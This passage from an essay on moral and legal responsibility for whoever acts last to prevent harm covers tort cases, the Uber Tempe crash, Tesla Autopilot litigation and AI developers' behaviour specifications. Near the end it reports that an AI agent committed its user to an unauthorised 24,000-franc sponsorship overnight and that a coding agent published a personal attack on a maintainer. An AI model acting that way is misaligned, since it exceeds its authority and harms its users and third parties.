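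This principle helps the last actor only when a deliberate human act comes between its failure and the harm. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a neighbour, the chatbot warns no one, and the user carries out the attack a week later. The user's choice comes between the chatbot's silence and the injury, so on Hart and Honoré's account the search for a cause would normally end with the user. The pedestrian looking at her phone makes no such choice, and she is careless before the car fails to brake.

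The principle has an important exception for people whose job was to guard against the deliberate act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. Although the theft was free and deliberate, the decorator was liable because he had a duty to take reasonable care to keep thieves out. So the principle cannot settle what a chatbot company owes to a user's victim, because a court must first decide whether the company had a duty to guard against the user.

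The principle also does not help a company that blames its machine, as the makers of the Law Commission's household robot might. Only a human act ends the search for who is responsible, so the search continues past the software to whoever built or deployed it.

### Three runners and a man on the pavement

Another argument against a special duty for the last actor is that it can be unfair. If a party that did nothing wrong has to bear the burden of preventing a harm, the person who created the danger escapes that burden. Antti Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* develops this argument for accidents in which somebody is bound to be at risk.

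In Kauppinen's main example, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot brake in time. She can hit the three students or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Counting lives favours hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong because the students' recklessness created the danger and Sven did nothing to invite it.

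He compares them with three marathon runners whom a misleading sign sends onto an open road. The runners also appear suddenly in front of a car and are just as much a cause of the danger, but they had every reason to believe the road was closed. He thinks the driver in this case should steer towards the one person on the footpath to spare the three.

The difference is what Kauppinen calls liability, meaning that a person has lost the right not to suffer a particular harm. It does not mean that the person deserves the harm or even deserves blame. Someone becomes liable in an unavoidable accident if it is possible to shift the risk to them and they meet three conditions:

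1. They were in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible chance of putting someone at risk.
2. They could have done something else without unreasonable cost.
3. They acted voluntarily.

The marathon runners fail the first condition, and students running from a terrorist attack would fail the second. If only one party is liable, whoever controls the vehicle should ordinarily direct the risk to that party. Kauppinen defends this principle by arguing that the liable students have a weaker complaint than Sven, because they could easily have chosen not to put anyone in harm's way.

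This argument gives opponents of a special duty only limited support. Kauppinen's principles apply when a vehicle can no longer avoid endangering someone. If Ricky can brake in time, they give no reason to hit the students, since braking spares everybody. In the case of the pedestrian with the phone, the principles imply that a car should not swerve into a bystander to save her, and that it might not have to attempt a manoeuvre that could kill its passenger, but it would still have to stop if it could.

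They can also count against the car's occupant. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, who maintains his driverless car well. A freak failure sends it off the road, where it must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to travel in a heavy machine that could foreseeably endanger others, while Janey was only sunbathing. The programmer, who has no special obligation to either of them, should therefore put more of the risk on Jerry. Because Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the software might choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's.

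Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that such a user is simply unlucky, having acted no differently from other users. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability. Many people will find it hard to accept that a careful passenger has lost any part of the right not to be killed, and few would buy a car designed on that assumption.

### Machines as judges of recklessness

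Kauppinen doubts that a vehicle could apply his principles. It would have to distinguish the reckless students from the misdirected runners by what they knew and intended, but both groups look much the same to a sensor that detects three people running. He thinks people are fairly good at making such judgments, as when a cyclist speeds into the road and drivers can tell whether he failed to notice them or assumed they would give way. He judged the task "quite impossible" for present and near-future vehicles.

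Mistakes would be serious even if the software were fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 people suddenly appear in front of driverless cars, 60 through recklessness and 40 through no fault of their own, and that the software classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It would label 56 people as reckless, 48 correctly and 8 wrongly, so one in seven of the people it treats as having lost a right would be blameless.

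Kauppinen was writing when driverless cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, and the software has improved much since then. The comparison with human drivers is also doubtful. His evidence that people judge recklessness well comes from everyday life, where they have time to look at a face. A driver with a second and a half to react may do little more than flinch. Neither the driver nor the car can see much of what would decide the matter, such as a misleading sign three streets away.

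He does not conclude that driverless cars should stay off the roads. Society sometimes accepts violations of rights to reduce harm overall, and he thinks driverless cars might save enough lives to justify the violations they involve. He also suggests a compromise in which humans take control where collisions with people are likely, though he concedes that this would probably mean more accidents in total. It would also recreate the hurried handovers in which a human is nominally the last actor but has too little time to prevent the harm.

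If a car's software cannot tell who has lost a right to protection through carelessness, the company should program it to brake for everyone. Giving reckless pedestrians less protection would require the software to judge fault, which Kauppinen thinks machines cannot do.

### Other people's share

The last actor can object to its total burden across emergencies, as well as to the burden of any single one, because it would have little to do if everyone else did their part. Pedestrians would look before crossing, parents would watch their children, and clinics would see patients promptly. Philosophers call the question of whether one party must do more because others have done less "taking up the slack".

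Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. David Miller took a related position in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He argued that people who have done their fair share may have good reasons to do more, but justice does not require it, and those who failed to do their share remain responsible for what is left undone.

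The hard case for this view is a pond with two drowning children and two adults beside it. One adult walks away. The other saves a child and could easily save the second. Under a strict fair-share rule, that adult has done enough and may leave, which almost nobody can accept. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argued that there is a duty to take up the slack. The people who ought to help should settle any unfairness among themselves, and the child should not suffer for it. The adult who saves both children has a grievance against the one who left, and Donald Wittman's charge on careless first actors would treat the case the same way.

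The strength of the complaint depends on how much room there is to absorb the burden. Suppose a taxi company gives 100,000 driverless rides a day, one ride in ten meets a careless pedestrian, and each encounter delays the ride by 5 seconds. The delays total about 14 hours a day, but they average only half a second per ride. No plausible account of fairness allows a company to run people over to spare its passengers an average delay of half a second.

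A chatbot company could face much heavier demands. If it had to make up for every overstretched clinic and every family that had stopped listening, it would have to provide something like a public health service to people whose problems it did not cause. Murphy's and Miller's arguments carry weight there, but they limit how much the company must do without excusing it from the easy steps it would owe if everyone else were doing their part.

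### A task is not a duty

Some objectors say that an AI system cannot have a special duty as the last actor because it cannot have duties at all. Someone with a duty must be able to understand it and choose whether to obey. Porter and colleagues argue that present systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They also list other reasons philosophers have given, including the systems' lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding, but do not base their own case on them.

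Opponents of a special duty accept that an AI system can have a task. An engineer may assign a car's software the task of avoiding pedestrians, and anyone can check whether it performs the task well. But they hold that the moral and legal duties belong to people and institutions. This distinction explains why people can say a smoke alarm is "responsible" for waking the household. If it stays silent, nobody thinks the alarm has wronged the family, though a person or institution may have.

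Porter and colleagues also propose that a reasonable task should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other tasks. "Stop for anyone in the road" meets these criteria fairly well, but "prevent any harm you become aware of" does badly on all four. It specifies no particular harm, it applies equally to a medical emergency and a rash purchase, a chatbot can rarely achieve it, and it conflicts with the tasks of respecting users' privacy and doing what they ask. This is a good argument against making an AI system a general guardian. It also implies that the fault lies with whoever assigns such a task, since the machine could not have refused it.

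### The responsibility gap

If the machine has no duty, responsibility would seem to fall on the people who make or operate it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that they may not be responsible either. A manufacturer is normally responsible for what a machine does because it knows how the machine works and controls what it will do. A machine that learns while in use can change its behaviour in ways its makers neither know nor control. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

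Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) illustrates the problem with an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the system might choose its own targets, or to blame the commanding officer for a choice the officer could not control. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. He concluded that using the weapon would be wrong, because fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for deaths.

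Both arguments rest on a quick step from not controlling a particular outcome to not being responsible for it. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park does not control whom it bites, but they are still to blame because they could foresee that it would bite somebody. A company that releases a system it cannot predict is in a similar position regarding the general kind of harm, even if the particular case surprises everyone. Sven Nyholm, whom Kauppinen cites, compares the users of driverless cars to supervisors, who share responsibility for their subordinates' work without doing it themselves.

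Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, and deny that this is always objectionable. Engineers build bridges to a standard of reliability that society has judged reasonable. If a bridge meets the standard and a freak storm brings it down, nobody need be at fault. On this approach, the people to blame are those who set the standard too low or failed to meet it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior person should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would guarantee that someone answers for the harm, but the person looks like a scapegoat unless they can also refuse to deploy the weapon.

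The replies narrow the gap Matthias described to harms that a careful company could not have foreseen even in general terms. For those harms, the open question is who should pay. A more ordinary difficulty is what Porter and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". So many people shape an AI system that it may be hard to identify any individual who contributed enough to be blamed. This is less serious for a company, which can have duties as an institution even when no single employee did very much.

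The objection that an AI system cannot hold a duty mostly shifts the question to the company using it. Suppose a swimming pool replaces its lifeguards with cameras that sound an alarm when a swimmer stops moving. The pool still owes its swimmers reasonable protection, even if the cameras cannot hold a duty. Suppose instead that a hotel beside a public lake installs the same cameras to watch for burglars, and one records a drowning. If the hotel had no duty to people in the lake, the camera's presence does not create one. Replacing people with machines neither removes a company's duty nor creates one. Whether having the last chance to act creates a special duty therefore has to be settled for companies, on grounds such as whether they caused the danger or undertook to prevent it.

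### What developers tell their models

AI developers have had to take a position on this when writing instructions for how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026. It says that Claude is "not the only safeguard against misuse", since Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude often have their own safeguards, as does society. Claude can therefore give people the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, although Anthropic still expects it to refuse when the possible harm is serious enough.

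The constitution also separates doing harm from allowing it, much as Foot did. Anthropic wants Claude to take "special responsibility for not itself causing harm", but wants the norms of Claude's role to limit its intervention to prevent harms nobody has asked it to address. Even the constitution's absolute prohibitions follow this distinction. Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but the prohibition does not require it to do whatever would prevent one.

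Anthropic's reasons for restraint concern Claude's circumstances more than rights or liberty. Claude often cannot verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, and people may deceive it to provoke a drastic response. It usually cannot take a day to think or ask a colleague. Because copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), one error of judgement can recur in many conversations. Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue. For now, it wants Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. When someone's life is at risk, however, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, and businesses that deploy it cannot remove this minimum.

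OpenAI has reached a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included a rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Under this rule, the model was supposed to point out a danger and suggest sources of help, but not contact the authorities or take other action outside the conversation. In the October version (*Model Spec*, 2025), most of the rules that no user or business can override are prohibitions, and when two of these rules conflict, "the model should default to inaction".

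The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that it was organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which leaves room for an unprompted warning.

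OpenAI's main reason is that people rather than the model should decide. The new Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may mention that the user could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same thinking on a larger scale, describing benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

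These are good reasons against letting a chatbot call the police on its own initiative, but much weaker reasons against small, reversible steps such as a warning, a question or a refusal to continue, which both companies' rules allow. They also do not apply easily to machines that are already moving. Inaction is a fairly safe default for software that produces text, but a car travelling at 12 m/s will keep moving if its software does nothing, like the train in Quinn's example.

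The most serious reply concerns the other safeguards. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three independent checks, and each misses 10 per cent of such requests. One in 1,000 gets through:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose each of the three checks becomes more lenient because the other two exist, and now misses 30 per cent of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 27 in 1,000 harmful requests get through. If strict checks each miss 10 per cent, but all miss the same requests, perhaps because they learned from similar data, 100 in 1,000 get through. Lenient checks block fewer harmless requests, however. Three strict checks that each block 5 per cent of these together block about 14 per cent, while three lenient checks that each block 1 per cent together block only about 3 per cent. A developer may reasonably let more harmful requests through to avoid needless refusals when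 the possible harm is minor, but hardly when it is a mass killing.

An AI model usually cannot find out whether a particular product has other checks, or whether those checks fail independently. The company that deploys the model can, and so can the developer when it runs the product itself. An AI agent that works overnight with nobody watching may be the last safeguard, even if its developer wrote its general instructions on the assumption that others exist. A developer that tells its model not to act as the last line of defence has taken on the job of making sure there is another safeguard.

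## The case for looking back to whoever designed the situation

A company can remove a safeguard long before anyone is in danger by skipping a repair, switching off a device, or leaving the final check to a person who is unlikely to manage it. When the emergency comes, nobody on the scene can stop the harm, so under a rule that considers only the last few seconds, nobody missed a chance to prevent it. Some judges and philosophers think that whoever decided which party would act last, and what that party would be able to do, should answer for the lost chance.

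### A tram with a bad brake

The best-known decision of this kind is *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915, usually cited as 1916), from the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Canada. The dead man, Sands, had been a passenger in a wagon approaching a railway crossing. Apparently neither he nor the driver looked along the track until they were too close to stop.

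In *Anderson v. Bingham & Garfield Ry. Co.*, decided by the Utah Supreme Court in 1950, the motorman of an electric railway car saw the danger and braked about 400 feet from a crossing. An effective brake would have stopped the car 100 feet short, but the company had sent it out with a defective one, and it ran through the crossing. Leaving aside the motorman's reaction time, the brake was working at less than three-quarters of its proper strength, because it could not stop the car in 400 feet when it should have needed only 300.

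The jury found that Sands had been careless, so under contributory negligence his estate would recover nothing unless the company had a last clear chance. The company could argue that it had none, since the motorman had done everything possible with the brake he had. The Privy Council rejected this argument because it would leave the company better off with "a bad brake but a good motorman" than with a good brake and a careless motorman.

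James quotes John Salmond's general statement of the principle, under which a defendant who would have had the last opportunity to prevent the harm, but for his own negligence, is treated as if he did have it. In Salmond's example, a man who drives a cart while drunk and hits another vehicle cannot excuse himself by saying that he was asleep at the bottom of the cart and so had no chance to avoid the collision.

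Most American courts disagreed, and *Anderson* explains why. In 1947, a motorist drove into the path of a train at a Utah crossing. He argued that the train's brakes were defective, in breach of a federal safety law. The court held that even if they were, the jury should not have considered last clear chance, because sending out a train with bad brakes might be a greater wrong than the motorist's but was not a later one. It reasoned that a railway had no duty to equip itself in advance to save people from their own carelessness.

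This is a good objection to making the railway pay for the whole loss, as *Loach* did, but it hardly justifies making the railway pay nothing, because the brake may have contributed to the collision as much as the motorist did. Courts that divide a loss no longer need to treat an old mistake as a new one. They can count the bad brake as a fault and assign it a share of the loss, as the UK Supreme Court did with the speed of the driver who hit the girl behind the school bus.

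Whether a company must prepare for other people's carelessness also depends on where it operates. In 1898 the Utah court upheld a verdict over the death of a deaf 14-year-old who walked in front of a streetcar with bad brakes. It reasoned that pedestrians in a city depend heavily on the condition of the streetcars. In *Anderson* the court let that decision stand but declined to extend it to railways outside town. A driverless taxi is much more like a city streetcar than a railway outside town.

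The legal scholar Fowler Harper proposed a compromise that would hold a defendant liable for lacking the equipment to discover a danger, such as a headlight, but not for lacking the equipment to avoid it. James could not see the basis for the distinction. It looks even weaker for driverless cars, because a company would be liable if it saved money on sensors but not if it saved the same money on brakes.

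It can also be hard to say whether a fault was early or late. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Stanley v. The National Fruit Company Limited* (1930), a truck followed six or eight feet behind a car as they turned a corner in Saskatoon. The car passed a man standing in the street, but the truck took a wider turn and hit him. Its driver could not see him until it was too late. The majority compared the driver to someone who lets himself be blindfolded and keeps driving, and held that driving on was a separate, later act of negligence. Chief Justice Anglin, dissenting, wanted a new trial to consider "disabling negligence", his term for an earlier fault whose effects continue until the accident. Both descriptions fit, since the driver gave up his view and then drove on without it. Software similarly drives on without a view when it keeps its speed despite being unable to detect what is ahead.

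Looking back also requires proof that the missing safeguard would have worked. An opinion in *Collins v. Shishido* suggests that someone who knowingly drives with defective brakes should perhaps lose the defence of contributory negligence, but that the injured person would still have to prove the facts needed for a last clear chance, including that the vehicle could have stopped with proper brakes. In *Loach*, the spare 100 feet proved this.

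### The doctor who did not read his journals

The philosopher Holly Smith examined the moral version of the problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, and the baby goes blind. A medical journal had recently described this danger, but the doctor had not read it. Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it left the doctor ignorant of the danger, and called the treatment an "unwitting wrongful act". The question is whether a doctor who is to blame for not reading the journal is also to blame for the blindness.

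There is a serious case against blaming the doctor for the harm. At the bedside, he was doing what he thought best for the baby, with no bad motive and no awareness of the risk. A colleague who skipped the same journal issue out of the same laziness, but happened to have no premature patients that month, would seem to have just as bad a character, and the two differ only in luck.

However, doctors ought to read journals because patients get hurt when they don't. It would be strange if a doctor's ignorance fully excused him when his own neglect caused it. A reasonable answer is that the doctor deserves the same blame as his colleague for neglecting his reading, but owes the blinded child something that the colleague owes nobody. Negligence law already works this way, since a careless person pays damages only if somebody gets hurt.

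*Loach* is in one respect an easier case than Smith's. Her doctor made himself unable to prevent the harm, so the same person is careless at one time and well-meaning at another. In *Loach*, the railway company did this to its motorman, who has a full excuse that does not extend to the company. Companies that build AI systems are usually in the railway's position, because they decide what somebody or something else will be able to do later.

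### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Software from Uber's self-driving unit was driving a Volvo SUV toward her at about 44 mph, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

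| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
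| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, the car started to slow and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez took the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked about 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it used to predict her path. She walked steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software kept restarting its prediction as if she were a new object.

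Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound the alarm.

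The system's maximum braking was 7 m/s², the same rate as in the earlier example of the pedestrian with the phone. A car braking at that rate from 44 mph (19.7 m/s) needs about 28 m to stop. Herzberg was about 50 m ahead when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so the car could still have stopped with room to spare. With 1.2 seconds left, it was too late to stop, but immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. The design gave up that reduction, much as California's last clear chance formula did not count a missed chance to reduce a harm.

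The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The case closely resembles *Loach*, except that Uber switched off a working safety device instead of failing to repair a broken one.

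Uber had a reason to disable Volvo's factory system. Two systems that control the same brakes can interfere with each other, and a careful engineer might well disable one. But disabling the factory system made it more important that Uber's software could brake in an emergency, and that software had the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system active while its own software drove, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

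### The operator behind the wheel

Unlike the motorman in *Loach*, Vasquez was at fault. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and looked up about a second before the impact. Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Vasquez therefore had a fairly clear last chance to prevent the collision, even after everything Uber had done.

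But Uber had chosen to rely on her. A few months earlier, it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person's main job was recording data, but their presence also made it harder for the operator to watch television. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Researchers had long known that people who monitor reliable machines tend to stop paying attention, a tendency they call automation complacency. If an operator looks away a third of the time and emergencies come at random, she will be looking away when about one in three begins.

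The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

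An NTSB finding of probable cause does not assign legal liability. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Still, the report names the person who acted last as the cause, and the people who put her there as contributors. The evidence would equally support putting Uber's decisions first, since they affected every trip its test cars made, not just Vasquez's.

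Criminal responsibility fell entirely on Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

A criminal court decides each defendant's guilt separately rather than dividing it between them. Vasquez's guilt therefore did not prevent prosecutors from charging Uber, just as one of Goodin's lifeguards is not excused by the other's failure. Uber was probably harder to charge because a prosecutor has to prove that the company committed a crime, and a poor safety culture consists of many decisions by many people. A driver recorded on video looking at a phone is much easier to prosecute, which explains the outcome but does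 not make it fair.

### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes human operators who take the blame for a system's failure although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

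One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped, but an indicator light went off, so the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve had power. People blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation, even though the instruments were misleading. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to its help suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings.

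Some operators who get blamed, including Vasquez, were careless. Elish's idea is therefore most useful as a claim about proportion, that an operator can deserve some blame and still receive more than her share. Experiments on shared control have similarly found that ordinary people tend to put more of the blame on the human when human and machine both make mistakes.

Accident investigators use a "substitution test" to help separate the two cases. They imagine replacing the operator with someone with the same training and information. If 95 out of 100 such people would have prevented the harm, the operator's own conduct explains most of what went wrong. If only 40 would have, the company has given people a job that most of them cannot do. For long, monotonous work, the imagined substitute should also have spent hours watching an uneventful road, because a fresh volunteer who expects an emergency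 will do far better than a real operator.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, proposed rules for this problem in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). They would treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a human driver, and make the manufacturer responsible when the computer drives negligently. If the car signals its occupant to take over, the occupant would have at least ten seconds before they could be legally at fault for not doing so.

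A car at 44 mph covers almost 200 m in ten seconds, whereas Uber's alarm sounded less than 4 m before impact. Under the rule, software that detects a hazard only 100 m ahead cannot pass the problem to the human and has to slow down or stop by itself. This prevents a manufacturer from handing over responsibility at the last moment and gives it a reason to build a car that does not need last-moment handovers.

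However, a grace period does not suit every arrangement. Vasquez's job was to watch the road continuously, with or without an alarm. If a company depends on constant supervision, its more relevant duty is to check that the supervisor is watching, and to slow or stop the car if she isn't. Cameras can monitor a supervisor's attention quite well, and Uber already had them in its cars.

### A driver reaches for his phone

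A Florida jury considered a similar division of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of a road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

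Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had taken his eyes off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to operate on a road it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure drivers paid attention, and had led people to expect too much of the system.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, later refused to overturn the verdict.

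The jurors held Tesla partly responsible for its design without excusing the driver. They assigned McGee, who had the last chance to prevent the harm, twice Tesla's share of the fault, which is defensible for someone who was pressing the accelerator while looking for a phone. The punitive award punishes Tesla's own conduct and is not divided according to fault, so Tesla owed much more than the plaintiffs' total losses despite having only a third of the fault. Quoting only the 33 per cent, or only the $243 million, misrepresents how the jury treated the designer.

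### An agent that works overnight

AI agents carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step, so more often nobody is present at the last chance to prevent harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

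California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the system acted autonomously. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another party was more at fault. The statute therefore does less than its supporters might hope. On Hart and Honoré's account, the system's decision could not have ended the search for a responsible party anyway, because only a human act can. But the statute saves victims from having to argue in every case that the system's autonomy is no defence. Yao notes that it does not specify how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

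Yao proposes finding the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor chooses the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. Heyneman wanted access to Davos but did not choose the sponsorship. Responsibility would therefore tend to fall on the companies that let the agent commit money without a spending limit or a request for approval, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it that power.

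If the agent instead replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the law's term for abandoning the job to pursue a private purpose. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a frolic. By analogy, the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

These comparisons explain why the user might not be liable, but not why the developer should be. When a contractor or a wandering employee injures somebody, the victim can sue that person. Nobody can sue the agent, so Yao needs another reason to choose the developer. The best one comes from *Loach*. The developer decided which actions the agent could take without asking anyone, and that decision removed the user's chance to stop it.

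In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose changes and blog about its work, and reportedly did not review the post. Because the incident changed character as it unfolded, Yao would separately examine the operator's broad permission, the writing of the attack and its publication without approval. The operator's share of responsibility would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

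Yao would require agents to describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it, which would give a person a last chance where there was none before. This requirement could also create a new moral crumple zone. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and a user needs 30 seconds to consider each request properly. That is 100 minutes of reading, and most people will start clicking "yes" long before the end. When an action approved this way causes harm, the developer can point to the user's approval.

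Yao would reduce this danger by requiring approval only for actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. A user who knowingly relaxes these controls may bear more of the fault, but a general permission given at the start would not cover everything the agent later does. Developers or deployers would also have to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and a court could draw conclusions against a company whose records were missing. These records would help with the problem in *Collins*, because without them a victim may be unable to prove that a safeguard would have made a difference.

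Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest using a system's features as evidence about the people behind it. They would treat the goals it pursues as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A court would then map how developers, deployers and users had each influenced the system. They compare this to Roman law, which gave slaves no legal personality but could hold a master liable for a slave's business dealings. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but his liability could be limited to the value of a fund if the slave was managing it on his behalf.

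In the Tempe crash, this method would draw attention to the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path, the one-second delay and the disabled factory brakes. All three trace back to decisions by people at Uber, not by Vasquez. Comparing a machine's predictions with a person's foresight needs care, though, because software may predict a danger that none of its designers had thought of. Its prediction shows that the danger was predictable, but not that the designers were careless before the software existed. The prediction is better used to ask why nobody had arranged for the system to act on it.

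### How far back to go

If every earlier decision counted, the search for who was responsible would never end. Arizona's government had welcomed driverless testing, Volvo had supplied the car, and somebody had put brick paths on the Mill Avenue median that looked like a place to cross. All of these were probably but-for causes of Herzberg's death, but that is not enough to make the people behind them responsible for it.

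A person should be blamed for the harm only if their earlier choice was at least careless when they made it. An engineer who accepts a one-second delay after careful testing is not at fault merely because the delay later proves fatal. The person must also have been able to foresee roughly what might follow. The philosopher Manuel Vargas discussed this requirement in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), using the example of Jeff, a teenager who deliberately becomes a jerk to make himself more popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off some employees with great insensitivity, without noticing that he is doing anything wrong. It seems right to blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen that he would do this.

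Vargas's example is a problem for anyone who thinks that blame must always go back to an earlier choice. It is a weaker objection to blaming companies that design safety systems, because foreseeing failures is a large part of their work. Uber only had to realise that people cross roads outside crosswalks and that bored operators look away; it did not need to predict Herzberg's death in particular. A developer of general-purpose software is less able to foresee what a stranger will build with it three years later, so its responsibility should usually be smaller.

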